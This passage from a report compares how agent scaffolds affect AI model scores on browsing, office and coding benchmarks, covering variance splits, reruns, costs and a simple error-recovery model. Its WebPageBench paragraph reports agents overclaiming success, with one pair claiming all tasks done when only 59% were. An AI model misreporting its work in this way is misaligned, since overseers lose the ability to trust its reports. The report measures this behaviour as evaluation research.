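| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high effort | 36.7% | 39.3% | −2.6 |
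| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | −10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 30.3% | 39.3% | −9.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | −2.3 |

Two scores on 300 tasks can differ by about eight points by chance, so six of the ten gaps are probably real. GPT-5 ranks first of the ten models with SeeAct and sixth with Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models do better with SeeAct and Claude models with Browser-Use, but GPT-4.1 is an exception.

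Averaged over the ten rows, the scaffolds are only about one point apart. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that makes this kind of result easier to read. It splits the variance of the scores in a grid of models and scaffolds into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{scaffold}} + V_{\text{pairing}}$$

The first part measures how far the models' averages differ, and the second how far the scaffolds' averages differ. The third, the pairing, is what remains, and it is large when particular models suit particular scaffolds. For these twenty scores, the model accounts for 53%, the scaffold for 1% and the pairing for 46%. Luck inflates the pairing share because Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once, but it probably explains no more than a fifth of that share. Zhang and colleagues predict that scaffold and pairing together outweigh the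 model, but in these scores they are about even with it, at 47% to the model's 53%.

The scaffold also changed the cost. Running GPT-5 on the whole benchmark cost $171 in SeeAct and $736 in Browser-Use, where it scored lower.

The gaps on GAIA are larger but harder to trust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high effort scored 64.2% in a general-purpose scaffold and 35.8% in Open Deep Research, a scaffold built for research questions. Claude Opus 4 did better in Open Deep Research, with 57.6% against 30.3% in the general-purpose scaffold. But Opus 4 scored 64.8% in the general-purpose scaffold when it had more room to reason, so the 30.3% may come from a faulty run. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent that hits a provider's rate limit can fail silently, and the benchmark then counts the failure as a wrong answer.

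Specialised scaffolds beat the general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons on two benchmarks that involve running or repairing code. On GAIA, the general-purpose scaffold led for six of nine models.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses an updated version of these data to estimate how well a ranking of models in one scaffold predicts their ranking in another, where 1 means the order is always the same. The estimate was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to rerun the code behind research papers. The Online-Mind2Web figure is rough because it is based on only two scaffolds.

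### Office and file work offline

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds on tasks that need no live websites. Each task gives the agent a private workspace of files, records or databases, and a program checks the finished files. In one task, the agent collects documents from participants. A revised résumé replaces the old one, but a declaration sent earlier remains valid, and the register and reminders must reflect both.

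The first version, from May 2026, had 106 tasks, and its six scaffolds differed by 23.8 points over the same set of models. The revised version has 300 tasks, seven scaffolds and ten models, and the scaffolds' overall averages range only from 59.7 to 66.3 out of 100. Tasks, models and scaffolds all changed between versions, so the reason for the smaller spread is unclear.

For nine of the ten models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart on the 274 tasks without images or other media. The models differed by about as much. Among the eight that Yao and colleagues reached through paid services, the best and worst were 4.8 to 11.6 points apart, depending on the scaffold. Both sets of gaps compare the highest and lowest scores from single runs, so chance widens them.

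The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in a scaffold called OpenCode and 25.9 in another, Goose. Part of the reason is that Qwen kept calling a tool named "read" or "read_file", which OpenCode provides and Goose does not (the section on search tools describes similar habits). Other models in Goose read the same files through the command line. In Goose, Qwen also sometimes worked out the right decisions but never wrote them to a file.

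Models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. This supports builders who expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. The effect is weaker when tasks must be completed perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, but the share of tasks it completed perfectly varied by nine points between scaffolds.

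### Coding studies and the missing rerun

Two ICML 2026 studies of command-line tasks measure the scaffold's effect differently and seem to disagree about its size. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. *How good is your harness?* reports that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. The best scaffold's lead is partly luck, though, and tends to grow with the number of scaffolds compared.

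Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that most earlier work lacked by running the same model in the same scaffold again. They used seven models and three scaffolds, mostly on coding tasks. On the 45 hardest tasks, these changes altered the following share of outcomes in the median comparison:

| What changed between two runs | Tasks whose result changed |
| --- | --- |
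| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool differed by 0.2 points, averaged over four models. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for the minimal scaffold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) similarly found that none of three fuller scaffolds raised the pass rate of any of four models compared with the same minimal scaffold.

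The choice of scaffold still made a large difference with some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue after a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above the minimal scaffold.

A poor adapter between a scaffold and a benchmark can also lower scores in a way that looks like a scaffold effect. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark on which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), scores on that benchmark varied by 27.4 points with the scaffold and 29.4 with the model.

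### What carries over to browsing

The lesson about reruns applies at least as strongly to browsing, because live pages change between runs. The finding about cost applies too, because a browsing scaffold also decides how much text to send at each step.

The small average effect is less likely to carry over to browsing agents. A coding agent with a command line can open any file and run the tests, so even a minimal scaffold gives it access to nearly everything it needs. A browsing agent can't see a covered button or the end of a page if the scaffold leaves it out. In the CORE tests, changing only the search tools raised the Tongyi model's score from 65.7% to 80.1%.

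The effect of a scaffold can depend on the size of the model's context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two settings of one coding scaffold, one of which shortens old tool results as the context fills and reacts when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, that setting raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two settings solved similar numbers of tasks on the same benchmark. A browser agent that reads long pages can fill even a large window, so it may benefit from shortening old results where a coding agent would not.

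In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) tested 24 pairs of models and scaffolds on 152 tasks in copies of shops, booking sites and similar pages. The best scaffold depended on the model. The sites recorded every completed action, so the researchers could compare an agent's claim of success with what it had done. One pair reported finishing all its tasks but had completed only 59%. The rate of overclaiming varied widely with the scaffold.

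HarnessBench, a companion to ClawBench and unrelated to Harness-Bench, is the most direct test of the scaffold's effect on live sites. It keeps the model fixed and runs six scaffolds on ClawBench's 153 errands. In June 2026 its leaderboard still held only placeholders, and its developers don't seem to have published scores since.

### A simple model of errors

Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and the scaffold lets it recover from a share $r$ of those mistakes. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

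$$P = \bigl(1 - \varepsilon(1 - r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent with a 2% chance of error at each of 30 steps succeeds $0.98^{30}$ = 55% of the time. If it can recover from half its errors, it succeeds $0.99^{30}$ = 74% of the time. A better model that made half as many errors would bring the same gain, so you can't tell from the final score whether the recovery or the model improved.

| Errors per step | Steps | No recovery | Recovery from half the errors |
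| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 30 | 55% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 30 | 94% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 300 | 55% | 74% |

In the second row, recovery adds only three points, which fits the view that better models make scaffolds less important. The third row suggests that builders keep working on scaffolds because people give better models longer tasks, where recovery helps more again.

Real errors are not independent. An agent that misreads a page carries the wrong figure into later steps. Some errors recur on every attempt, as in the office tests, and retrying doesn't help on a site that blocks the agent. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If half the tasks have no errors and the other half have 4% per step, the average is 2%, but the agent succeeds on 65% of tasks, compared with 55% when every task has the same error rate. Recovering from half the errors then raises success to 77%, a gain of 13 points instead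 of 19.

Recovery from errors also depends on both the model and the scaffold. In Harness-Bench, agents recovered after 90% of the tool errors in a sample of general tasks. Tool errors are easier to recover from because the tool reports them. The most common problems in that sample were failures to check the work, which produce no error message. Kapoor and colleagues found that runs in which the agent corrected an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, but this may be partly because agents correct themselves more often on easier tasks.

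### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, several times each. More tasks alone won't do it, as a formula from Hardy and colleagues shows. The reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\,n_S}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ measures lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining noise. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are $n_T$ and $n_S$. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on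 the benchmarks they studied.

A full test on live sites is affordable. Running eight models in six scaffolds three times on each of ClawBench's 153 tasks would take about 22,000 runs. The April ClawBench runs cost about $2.20 each on average, so the total would be roughly $49,000, slightly more than Kapoor and colleagues spent. Claw-SWE-Bench has already run a coding test of this size, with seven scaffolds, three models, 350 tasks and three runs.

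Each scaffold's developers should check its connection to the benchmark before the runs begin. The runs should then alternate between scaffolds, so that a site's redesign affects all of them equally. One scaffold should be as simple as possible, to test whether current models still need a more complex one. If the pairing share stayed near the 46% in the table above, a builder could not choose a model from a leaderboard that used someone else's scaffold.
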